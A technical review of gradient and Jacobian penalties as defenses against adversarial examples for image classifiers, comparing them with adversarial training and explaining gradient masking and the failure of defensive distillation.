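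A gradient penalty also fades as the margin grows, but sooner than adversarial training does. For logistic regression, ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ equals ε‖w‖₁ times the probability of the wrong class *before* the attack. If the worst perturbation reduces an image's margin from 4 to 0.08, the classifier still gets it right, but the probability of the wrong class rises from 1.8% to 48%. This image therefore has a strong effect on the weights in adversarial training, but very little through the gradient penalty. I expect this difference to matter most at large budgets, where confident answers can still be wrong after an attack.

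Galloway and colleagues dispute that the pressure of adversarial training fades in practice. When they trained the same classifier with ε at 0.25, the pressure persisted because many images never reached a margin large enough to survive the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had allowed for this, warning that adversarial training makes underfitting worse. The pressure does fade for each image the model classifies confidently, but there are few such images when ε is large.

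Galloway and colleagues also found that weight penalties did more for this classifier than the earlier failure with maxout networks suggested:

| Training of the 3-versus-7 classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 98.4% | 1% |
| Penalty on squared weights, λ = 3.25 | about 96% | 36% |
| Penalty on absolute weights, λ = 3.25 | about 96% | 57% |
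| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 96% | 71% |

FGSM is the strongest l-infinity attack on a linear classifier, so these robust accuracies are exact, not just upper bounds. Adversarial training was still the best defense against the attack it was trained on, but Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay because an attacker could reduce the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance by setting a few pixels to white. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) also reports that raising the weight decay of a small convolutional network from 0.0001 to 0.1 forced attackers to use larger perturbations.

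### Larger images, larger gradients

The l1 norm of the gradient adds up one term per pixel, so it may grow with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the damage from an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, if the weights keep the same typical size. But engineers usually start training with smaller weights for units with more inputs, to keep signals from exploding or dying out from layer to layer. A unit with d inputs gets random weights of typical size 1/√d, so an attacker who changes every input by ε moves the unit's output by about d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

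Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds for deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of their architecture. Their proof assumes that

- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- the weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated;
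- every pixel reaches the output through similar sets of connections, which is nearly true of convolutional networks.

By this rule, a network for color images of 224 by 224 pixels starts out seven times as vulnerable as one for images of 32 by 32. The theorems assume weights like those of a network before training, and they do not cover residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers.

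To test whether the rule holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew with √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger PGD training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. This may explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no such growth when they enlarged MNIST digits. Larger images do not necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable, but they can when a deep network is trained with weak regularization.

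The same experiments revealed a problem for any penalty applied only at the training images. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap was larger for larger images.

### Resistance to examples made for other networks

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) analyzed double backpropagation as a defense, which to their knowledge no one had done before. They used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, converted to grayscale) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). On each dataset, they trained the same convolutional network in four ways: without a defense, with defensive distillation, with FGSM adversarial training at an ε of 0.3, and with the gradient penalty.

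They tried a range of values for λ and discarded any that brought accuracy on clean validation images below 97% of normal. From the rest, they chose the value with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made for other networks. This procedure selects for resistance to transferred examples, which an attacker makes on one network and uses against another, but not for resistance to white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the defended network itself.

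The results follow the same division. Against transferred FGSM examples, the penalized networks were the most accurate at large budgets, and adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3. But the penalized networks were vulnerable to white-box FGSM, and the examples made for them fooled all the other networks as well. An attacker without access to a defended network could therefore train a penalized network of their own and transfer examples from it. (The distilled networks sometimes seemed to resist white-box FGSM, but only because their gradients had vanished.)

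On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best accuracy under white-box attacks and most transferred attacks. The two defenses also tended to fail on different images, which suggests that they work differently at these perturbation sizes, although they are equivalent at small ones. The combination still failed against adversarial examples made for penalized networks.

Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training does. Their evidence supports this for transferred examples, but not for white-box attacks. Their accuracy figures also come from one-step attacks, which are much weaker than PGD.

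A study with 11 people used multi-step attacks to find out what successful attacks look like. Each person saw 30 altered digits, all of which had fooled a network, and named the two most plausible labels for each. The MNIST attack changed a few pixels at a time, and the SVHN attack took repeated small gradient steps toward a chosen wrong label.

| Result | Undefended | Distilled | Gradient penalty |
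|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person chose the attacker's label | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: person chose the attacker's label | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the attacker's label plausible or could not recognize any digit. Attacks on penalized networks more often produced images that looked like another digit, as one would hope for from a robust network. But the differences in unreasonable mistakes between penalized and undefended networks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN). The study also included no adversarially trained networks, and it used a variant of the penalty and shorter training than the accuracy tests.

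The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

### A cheaper estimate and stronger attacks

Finlay and Oberman tested the penalty on larger networks and with better attacks. They found double backpropagation too slow at that scale, so they estimated the squared gradient length from two values of the loss:

‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ ((ℓ(x + h·d) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

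Here d is the gradient scaled to length 1, and h is a small step, which they set to 0.01. One ordinary backward pass computes d, and a second differentiates the right-hand side with d held fixed. This was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. It also makes the penalty very close to adversarial training, since x + h·d is a one-step l2 attack on the image.

Finlay and Oberman justify the penalty with two bounds on the smallest perturbation that can change the answer. They measure the loss as the largest probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the correct one, so the answer is correct as long as the loss is below zero. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation smaller than −ℓ(x)/L can change the answer. Their other bound uses the gradient at the image. No perturbation smaller than ε can change the answer if

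(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

where the norm of the gradient is the dual one. The term ω(ε) is a relative of the linearity gap γ: it is the most by which the loss can exceed its straight-line prediction, at any image, within the budget.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 80% and the next class 10%, so that the loss is −0.7. Typical values for their most strongly penalized CIFAR-10 network are a gradient length of 0.35 and an ω of 0.05 at a distance of 1, which make the left side (0.7 − 0.05)/0.35 = 1.86. Because this exceeds 1, no perturbation of length 1 could change the answer. For the undefended network, ω was already 1.80 at a distance of 0.5. The bound guarantees nothing there, because −ℓ(x) cannot exceed 1.

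These bounds would be guaranteed to hold if L and ω were known exactly, but Finlay and Oberman could only estimate them from samples. Their results show that the estimates can be too low. For the CIFAR-10 network with the stronger l1 penalty, the second bound implied an error of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks caused an error of 58.7%.

For the attacks, they took 1,000 random images and combined PGD with three other methods, including one that needs no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The results on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks were:

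| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

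The penalty clearly gave real robustness, which held up against an attack that does not use gradients. Finlay and Oberman call it competitive with adversarial training, but adversarial training at 2/255 beat the stronger penalty on all three accuracies. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained network was ahead by almost 13 percentage points. The penalty's advantage was that it took about half the time. The difference between the methods was small at a small budget and large at a large one, which fits the first-order argument.

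Under l2 attacks, the strongest penalty did best, with an average successful perturbation of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 for the undefended network. This comparison favors the penalty because it was designed for l2 attacks, while the adversarial training used l-infinity attacks. The penalized network's clean accuracy was also lower, at 79.7%.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. The stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7%. At 8/255, robust accuracy was only 4.1%. Training took 34 hours instead of 20. They had no adversarially trained network for comparison because training one would have taken too long. In 2024, other researchers came much closer to matching adversarial training on ImageNet by using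 smooth activation functions.

On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman's stronger l2 penalty made the loss much straighter as well as flatter, although it does not target straightness directly. It reduced the average gradient length from 3.05 to 0.35, a factor of about 9, and ω at a distance of 0.5 from 1.80 to 0.02, a factor of 90. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave almost the same values, 0.40 and 0.02. Finlay and Oberman attribute the straightening to the finite step h, which makes the gradient estimate pick up some curvature. That can be only part of the reason, because a step of 0.01 is tiny compared with a distance of 0.5. On ImageNet, the gradient and ω both fell by a factor of 4 to 5, so the loss became flatter but hardly any straighter relative to its slope. Because ω is estimated by sampling, it may also miss the worst points.

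### Features that matter for only one class

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* that gradient penalties have a built-in weakness. They interpret a classifier's logits zᵢ(x) as defining a joint probability density of image x and class i, proportional to e^(zᵢ(x)). If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the log density of images within class i is ∇zᵢ(x). Penalizing this gradient smooths the density for one class at a time, so they think it can leave the network relying on weak features that behave consistently for the labeled class but erratically for others. They propose penalizing Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i, to smooth the density of images over all classes together.

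The derivation is about the gradient of one logit, though, and double backpropagation penalizes the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy with correct class y, this is

∇ℓ = Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y

which contains the logits of all classes. The objection therefore applies to double backpropagation only in a weaker form. Each wrong class counts in proportion to its probability, so a feature that affects only a very unlikely class goes almost unpenalized.

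Yang and colleagues tested their idea on BlockMNIST, in which each image contains a digit and a meaningless pattern above or below it. They measured robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and "leakage", the extent to which the pattern influences the network's output.

| Training | Leakage | Robust accuracy, l-infinity | Robust accuracy, l2 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 99.1% |
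| Gradient penalty | 3.46 | 21.1% | 83.5% | 94.6% |
| Penalty of Yang and colleagues | 2.26 | 29.4% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 3.32 | 0.0% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 2.31 | 28.1% | 92.8% | 99.0% |

The leakage figures support the argument, since the gradient penalty barely reduced the pattern's influence. Yang and colleagues point out that FGSM training resembles a gradient penalty and has similar leakage. But the two methods were far from equivalent here, since FGSM training had zero robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks, compared with 21.1% for the penalty. The penalty also made the network more robust without eliminating the pattern's influence, so leakage cannot fully explain vulnerability.

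Yang and colleagues' results on photographs are mixed. In a dataset of celebrity faces, most blond people are women, and an ordinary network that predicts hair color relies partly on gender. Its accuracy on the group it handled worst was 49.9%. The gradient penalty raised this to 82.7%, close to the 85.6% of their own method, although gender is the kind of misleading feature that the penalty should have left in place. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, the gradient penalty lowered the worst group's accuracy from 62.9% to 58.2%, while their method reached 63.8%.

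## Penalizing the Jacobian of the class scores

A penalty on the gradient of the loss weights each wrong class by its probability, so it has little effect on very unlikely classes and shrinks toward zero as the network becomes confident. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits weights all classes equally, however confident the network is.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Suppose the network assigns an image to class c, and let g(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x) be its lead over another class j. The label can change to j only once g has fallen to zero. The gradient predicts that a perturbation δ changes g by δ·∇g(x). The shortest perturbation that removes the lead points directly against ∇g and lowers g by ‖δ‖₂ · ‖∇g‖₂, so its length is

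d_j = (z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖₂

The smallest d_j over all other classes estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary. For an l-infinity budget, the denominator is the l1 norm of the same gradient.

Here is an example with three classes and two pixels:

| Class | Logit | Gradient of the logit | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 6 | (3, 4) | |
| 2 | 4 | (3, 2) | 2 / 2 = 1 |
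| 3 | 1 | (−3, −4) | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |

The nearest boundary is the one with class 3, although class 3 has the lowest logit. Class 3 has a probability of only 0.6%, so it contributes a quarter as much to the gradient of the loss as class 2 does. A penalty on the loss gradient would therefore act mostly on a boundary that is farther away.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

The distance formula is exact for linear classifiers, but in a deep network g may become steeper on the way to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore replaced the gradient at the image with the largest gradient within some radius R of it. Their theorem says that no perturbation of length α or less can change the label, where

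α = max over R of min { R, minⱼ (z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / max over ‖y−x‖ ≤ R of ‖∇z_c(y) − ∇z_j(y)‖ }

The guarantee holds because, along any path inside the ball, g can fall by at most the length of the path times the largest gradient in the ball. It can't exceed R, because the gradient may be larger outside the ball. In the example, suppose that within 0.4 of the image, the gradient of the difference between classes 1 and 3 never exceeds 12.5, and the one for classes 1 and 2 never exceeds 5. Both ratios are then at least 0.4, so no perturbation smaller than 0.4 can change the label.

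Finding the largest gradient in a ball is hard, so Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound on it for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU. The computation grows rapidly with more layers. They also tried a global Lipschitz constant, but in their ordinary networks the local bound gave guarantees up to eight times as large as the global one did. They argue that this is because a good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, and the steep zones alone determine the global constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the global constant for networks built to have a small one.

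To improve the guarantee, they trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. For n training images and K classes, it is

Ω = 1/(nK²) · Σᵢ Σ_{l,m} ‖∇z_l(xᵢ) − ∇z_m(xᵢ)‖₂²

This is only a stand-in for the quantity in the theorem, since it measures gradients at the training images and not in the regions around them. Expanding the squares for one image shows how it relates to the Frobenius norm:

Ω = (2/K) · (‖J‖²_F − K · ‖ḡ‖²), where ḡ is the average of the K logit gradients

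The cross-Lipschitz penalty excludes changes that are equal across all logits, which affect neither the label nor the cross-entropy. A network can remove these changes without affecting either one by subtracting the mean of its last layer's weight vectors from each vector. With matching coefficients, the cross-Lipschitz penalty and the penalty on the logits' Jacobian therefore favor the same networks.

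On MNIST, the penalty increased both the robustness guarantees and the size of the perturbation an attack needed, with similar or better test error. For one handwritten 1, the attack needed a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The first two altered images still looked like a 1, while the third looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

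The results on other datasets were weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not give one-layer networks significantly better guarantees than other regularizers did. On photographs of German traffic signs, dropout gave clearly better clean accuracy and resisted the attack about as well. Hein and Andriushchenko also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, but could not compute a guarantee for it. With the penalty, the attack needed perturbations two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but clean accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. Their attack uses only the gradients at the original image, so a multi-step attack could well find smaller perturbations.

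### Distance and generalization

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* gives a reason to want a large distance to the boundary even without an attacker. Suppose every training image is at least γ away from the nearest decision boundary, and images vary in only k independent ways, far fewer than the number of pixels. With m training images, the gap between training error and test error is then at most about

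constant / √(γᵏ · m)

Doubling the distance reduces this bound as much as having 2ᵏ times as many training images, or 1,024 times as many if k is 10. The bound does not depend on the depth or width of the network. The distance stays large if the margins are large and the spectral norm of the Jacobian is small around the training images. This led to a Jacobian penalty, which was tested on datasets including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The penalty was meant to improve accuracy on new images, not to defend against attacks.

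### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, used the penalty as a defense. They started from the distance formula and bounded its denominator. For any two rows a and b of the Jacobian, ‖a − b‖² is at most 2(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²), which is at most 2‖J‖²_F. The estimated distance is therefore at least

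margin / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

In the three-class example, the bound is 2 / (1.41 × 7.94) = 0.18, which is loose compared with the estimated distance of 0.5. It applies only to the straight-line estimate, so it guarantees nothing about the network itself.

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network normally until its accuracy was high, then continued training with the Jacobian penalty. On MNIST, this gave slightly better clean accuracy (98.44% instead of 98.35%) and slightly more robustness than using the penalty from the start. It also lets anyone add the defense to a network that is already trained.

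Their main attack was DeepFool, which uses the distance formula to estimate which boundary is nearest, moves the image toward it, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. Each distance below is the average length of the successful perturbations, as a percentage of the image's Euclidean length.

| Defense | MNIST, clean | MNIST, distance | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, distance | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, distance |
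|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 20.7% | 88.8% | 1.21% | 59.6% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 1.23% | 60.7% | 1.23% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 99.3% | 23.4% | 88.6% | 1.43% | 62.6% | 0.76% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.6% | 29.0% | 88.9% | 2.08% | too slow | too slow |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 34.2% | 89.2% | 3.42% | 59.2% | 1.55% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.0% | 36.3% | 88.5% | 6.03% | 60.4% | 3.34% |

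The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without any loss of clean accuracy. Its advantage over the penalty on the loss gradient would be expected if that penalty weakens on confident images. Its advantage over the cross-Lipschitz penalty is harder to explain, since the two differ only in a part that a network can remove without changing its predictions. The likely reasons are the choice of coefficients and the square root that Jakubovitz and Giryes take in their own penalty but not in the other. The cross-Lipschitz penalty also didn't have to be too slow for CIFAR-100. They count K(K−1)/2 differences between gradients, which is 4,950 for 100 classes, but the expansion above needs only the 100 gradients.

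The comparison with adversarial training is not very informative, because Jakubovitz and Giryes used a weak version of it. They mixed some adversarial examples into each training batch, which barely changed the distance on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, raising the share of adversarial examples from 10% to 50% reduced the distance from 23.7% to 18.7%, below that of the undefended network. They also tested FGSM, against which the Jacobian penalty again did best, and an attack that changes one pixel at a time, but they did not test PGD.

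They also tested whether penalizing the derivatives of an earlier layer with respect to the pixels is enough. On MNIST, the distance was 34.2% with the penalty on the logits, 28.2% with the penalty one layer earlier, and 23.2% two layers earlier. They suggest that larger weights in the layers after the penalized one can offset the penalty. Gu and Rigazio's shortcut is different because it sums a penalty over every layer.

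On CIFAR-10, the distance peaked at 4.83% with a penalty weight λ of 2, where clean accuracy was 86.3%. Raising λ to 5 reduced the distance to 4.60% and clean accuracy to 81.5%. Under the distance formula, a smaller Jacobian increases the distance only if the margin shrinks proportionally less.

### One random projection instead of one pass per class

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of all the logit gradients, so computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. In the three-class example, the sum is 25 + 13 + 25 = 63. It can be estimated with a single backward pass by picking one logit at random and multiplying its squared gradient length by three. The estimate is 75, 39 or 75, which is 63 on average.

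Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use a random mixture of all the logits instead of a single one. For each image, they draw a random vector v with one entry per class and scale it to length 1. One backward pass from the number v·z gives its gradient with respect to the pixels, which equals vᵀJ. With C classes, the estimate is C times the squared length of this gradient. Its average is exactly right:

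C · E[‖vᵀJ‖²] = C · E[vᵀJJᵀv] = C · tr(JJᵀ · E[vvᵀ]) = tr(JJᵀ) = ‖J‖²_F

Here E is the average over random vectors and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The third step works because v has no preferred direction and its squared entries add up to 1, so E[vvᵀ] is the identity matrix divided by C. (One of the formulas that Hoffman and colleagues print leaves out the factor C, but their algorithm includes it.)

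A single estimate can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues show that, with C classes, its variance is at most 2(C−1)/(C+2) times the square of the true value. For ten classes, that means a typical error of up to 122%. But the errors for different images are independent and partly cancel, so over a batch of 100 similar images the typical error is about 12%. On MNIST, one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without a penalty. For ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10, it took about twice as long.

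*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used the same projection to improve clean accuracy, and reported that penalizing the logits worked somewhat better than penalizing the probabilities. Walker and colleagues describe a version with a random vector u in pixel space. The average of ‖Ju‖² is also ‖J‖²_F if the entries of u are independent with variance 1, and computing Ju takes a forward pass instead of a backward one.

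Hoffman and colleagues measured clean accuracy and the size of the Jacobian with each regularizer alone:

| Regularizer | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ‖J‖_F | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ‖J‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

On MNIST, weight decay alone shrank the Jacobian by a factor of seven, while the Jacobian penalty shrank it by a factor of 30 without lowering accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

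They then attacked the networks with PGD, in steps of 1/255 up to a total of 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest successful l2 perturbation. They plot accuracy against perturbation size. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty beat adversarial training under both attacks. However, the adversarial training used FGSM with perturbations of at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, which is far smaller than the largest perturbations in the test.

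On CIFAR-10, the penalty still helped against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but when Hoffman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, the results under PGD were mixed at large perturbations. They suspect that PGD was missing nearby adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they had not tuned carefully, also found no adversarial example at any distance for some ResNet-18 images. Large enough perturbations can fool any useful classifier, so the attack was not working properly, and those networks may be less robust than the curves indicate. Their ImageNet results also show a gain, but they ran each setting only once and call the results preliminary.

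Hoffman and colleagues write that the penalty can typically double the distance to an adversarial example without much loss of clean accuracy. This gain is useful but much smaller than the drop in the Jacobian norm, which on MNIST was more than fourfold even compared with weight decay. The distance formula would predict a larger gain if the margins had stayed the same. Part of the drop probably came from smaller logits, which lower the Jacobian without moving any decision boundary.

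### Matching the norm to the attack

The Frobenius norm describes the effect of a typical random perturbation. To describe the worst one, let ‖J‖_{p→q} be the largest possible ratio between the q-norm of the change in the logits and the p-norm of the perturbation that causes it. This is called an operator norm, and for p = q = 2 it is the spectral norm. If the logits change linearly within the budget, then

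max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ‖z(x+δ) − z(x)‖_q = ε · ‖J(x)‖_{p→q}

Training a network to keep its logits stable under the worst perturbation is therefore the same as penalizing this operator norm at the training images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved a general form of this equivalence in *Adversarial Training Is a Form of Data-Dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2020). The gradient of ½‖Jδ‖² with respect to δ is JᵀJδ, so each gradient step of an l2 attack is also a step of the power method, the standard way to find a matrix's spectral norm. The equivalence holds for a loss on the change in the logits, not for cross-entropy, and only while the perturbation budget is small enough that the logits are approximately linear in the perturbation.

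The norm in the penalty should therefore match the attack. Consider two gradients of Euclidean length 1 on an MNIST image, one with all its weight on a single pixel and one spread evenly over all 784. An l2 penalty treats them the same. But an attacker who may change every pixel by ε gains 28 times as much from the spread-out gradient, while one who may change only a single pixel gains 28 times as much from the concentrated one. The Jacobian penalty's only setback in Jakubovitz and Giryes's experiments was on MNIST, where it did worse than the loss-gradient penalty against the attack that changes one pixel at a time. They attribute this to such a mismatch. The choice of norm may matter less in practice, though, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that l1 and l2 penalties on the loss gradient gave nearly the same results.

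Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalize another operator norm of the Jacobian, the two-to-infinity norm, which is the largest Euclidean length of any row. They write the Jacobian with one row per pixel, so the penalty applies to the pixel that most influences the logits.

Computing every row would take too long, so the method estimates the row lengths without building the matrix A. The diagonal of B = AAᵀ holds the squared row lengths. If X is a vector of random signs, multiplying entry i of BX by Xᵢ gives Bᵢᵢ plus terms with random signs, which average out to zero. The method averages this value over a few random vectors, picks the row with the largest estimate and computes that row's length exactly. In training, this takes five products with the Jacobian per step. An earlier method, based on the power method, can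 converge to the wrong row. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose longest row has length 2, it returns 1 in about 30% of runs.

Tsyganov and colleagues tested the penalty with WideResNet-16-10 on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used FGSM and PGD with only two steps, both with a budget of 2/255. The accuracies under PGD, averaged over three runs, were:

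| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

The new penalty also improved clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, applying it only once every 50 training steps still raised clean accuracy by up to one percentage point and added almost no training time.

These results are weak evidence of robustness. The undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 24.4% under FGSM to 11.7% under two-step PGD, so an attack with more steps would probably lower all the figures further. Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty kept 81.5% accuracy at the same perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, but it lowered clean accuracy. The penalties that Tsyganov and colleagues compared were probably too mild to add much robustness.

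The results don't support the matching rule either. With one row per pixel, the two-to-infinity norm measures the damage from an attacker who changes a single pixel, whereas FGSM and PGD changed every pixel a little. A penalty on the infinity norm, which nominally matches those attacks, reached only 19.7% on TinyImageNet, no better than using no penalty.

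## How a gradient can shrink while the network stays easy to fool

In Hoffman and colleagues' experiments, the penalty shrank the Jacobian much more than it increased the distance to an adversarial example. A small gradient does not guarantee a distant decision boundary, because a network can also shrink its gradients by rescaling its scores, by pushing its units to where they barely respond, or by being flat at the training images and steep a little farther away. Each can cause gradient masking, which leaves an attacker without a usable gradient.

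### Rescaling the scores

Consider a linear classifier with two classes. At some image, its margin m is 2 and the gradient of the margin has a Euclidean length of 4, so the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is 4 times the probability of the wrong class, or 4 × 0.119 = 0.48. Now multiply the classifier's scores by a constant:

| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Gradient of the margin | Loss | Gradient of the loss | Distance to the boundary |
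|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 |

The three classifiers agree on the label of every image, so they are equally easy to fool. Yet the gradient of the loss is smaller in the first and last rows than in the middle one. Smaller scores shrink every derivative. Larger scores increase the gradient of the margin, but they reduce the probability of the wrong class much faster, so the gradient of the loss still shrinks.

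Training discourages smaller scores because they raise the loss. But larger scores lower both the loss and a penalty on the loss gradient, so only something else, such as weight decay, keeps the scores from growing. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits does discourage larger scores, since the gradient of the margin grows with them.

Double backpropagation does not seem to have shrunk gradients this way in practice. On MNIST, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalized networks gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than the other networks did, whereas inflated scores would have lowered those probabilities.

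FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a tiny gradient does not stop it unless the computer rounds those entries to zero. If the scores in the example were 100 times larger, the gradient would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵. Standard 32-bit arithmetic would round that to zero, because its smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network that was still easy to fool although almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Their self-adjusting PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD far more effective, and the full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 40.2%.

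To avoid this problem, one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD maximizes a ratio of logits instead of the cross-entropy:

−(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 6, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −2/5 = −0.4. It is still −0.4 if the logits are 60, 40 and 10.

### Saturated units

Defensive distillation has much the same effect as multiplying the scores. The defender trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax, which makes its probabilities softer. A second network of the same size learns to reproduce these probabilities, with its logits also divided by T. At test time the defender drops the division, so the second network's logits are about T times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner found that with T at 100, the absolute values of the logits summed to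 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) interprets the small gradients that result from distillation as a sign that the network is smoother around the data. At a distillation temperature of 100, the average size of the gradient's entries was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. But larger logits would also produce such small gradients without moving the decision boundaries.

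Ross and Doshi-Velez found evidence for this second explanation. On MNIST and notMNIST, the FGSM gradients of their distilled networks vanished, so the attack usually left the images unchanged. Against perturbations made for other networks, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse.

An attacker can also get a usable gradient from the distilled network itself by targeting a particular wrong class. In the two-class example with scores multiplied by 10, the gradient of the loss is 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct class and 40 for the wrong class, whose loss is log(1 + e^m). When Ross and Doshi-Velez used a targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled networks were as vulnerable as the others.

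Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, restored the division by T in an attack that changes one pixel at a time. With this and two other small modifications, the attack made a distilled network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded for 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average, though they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

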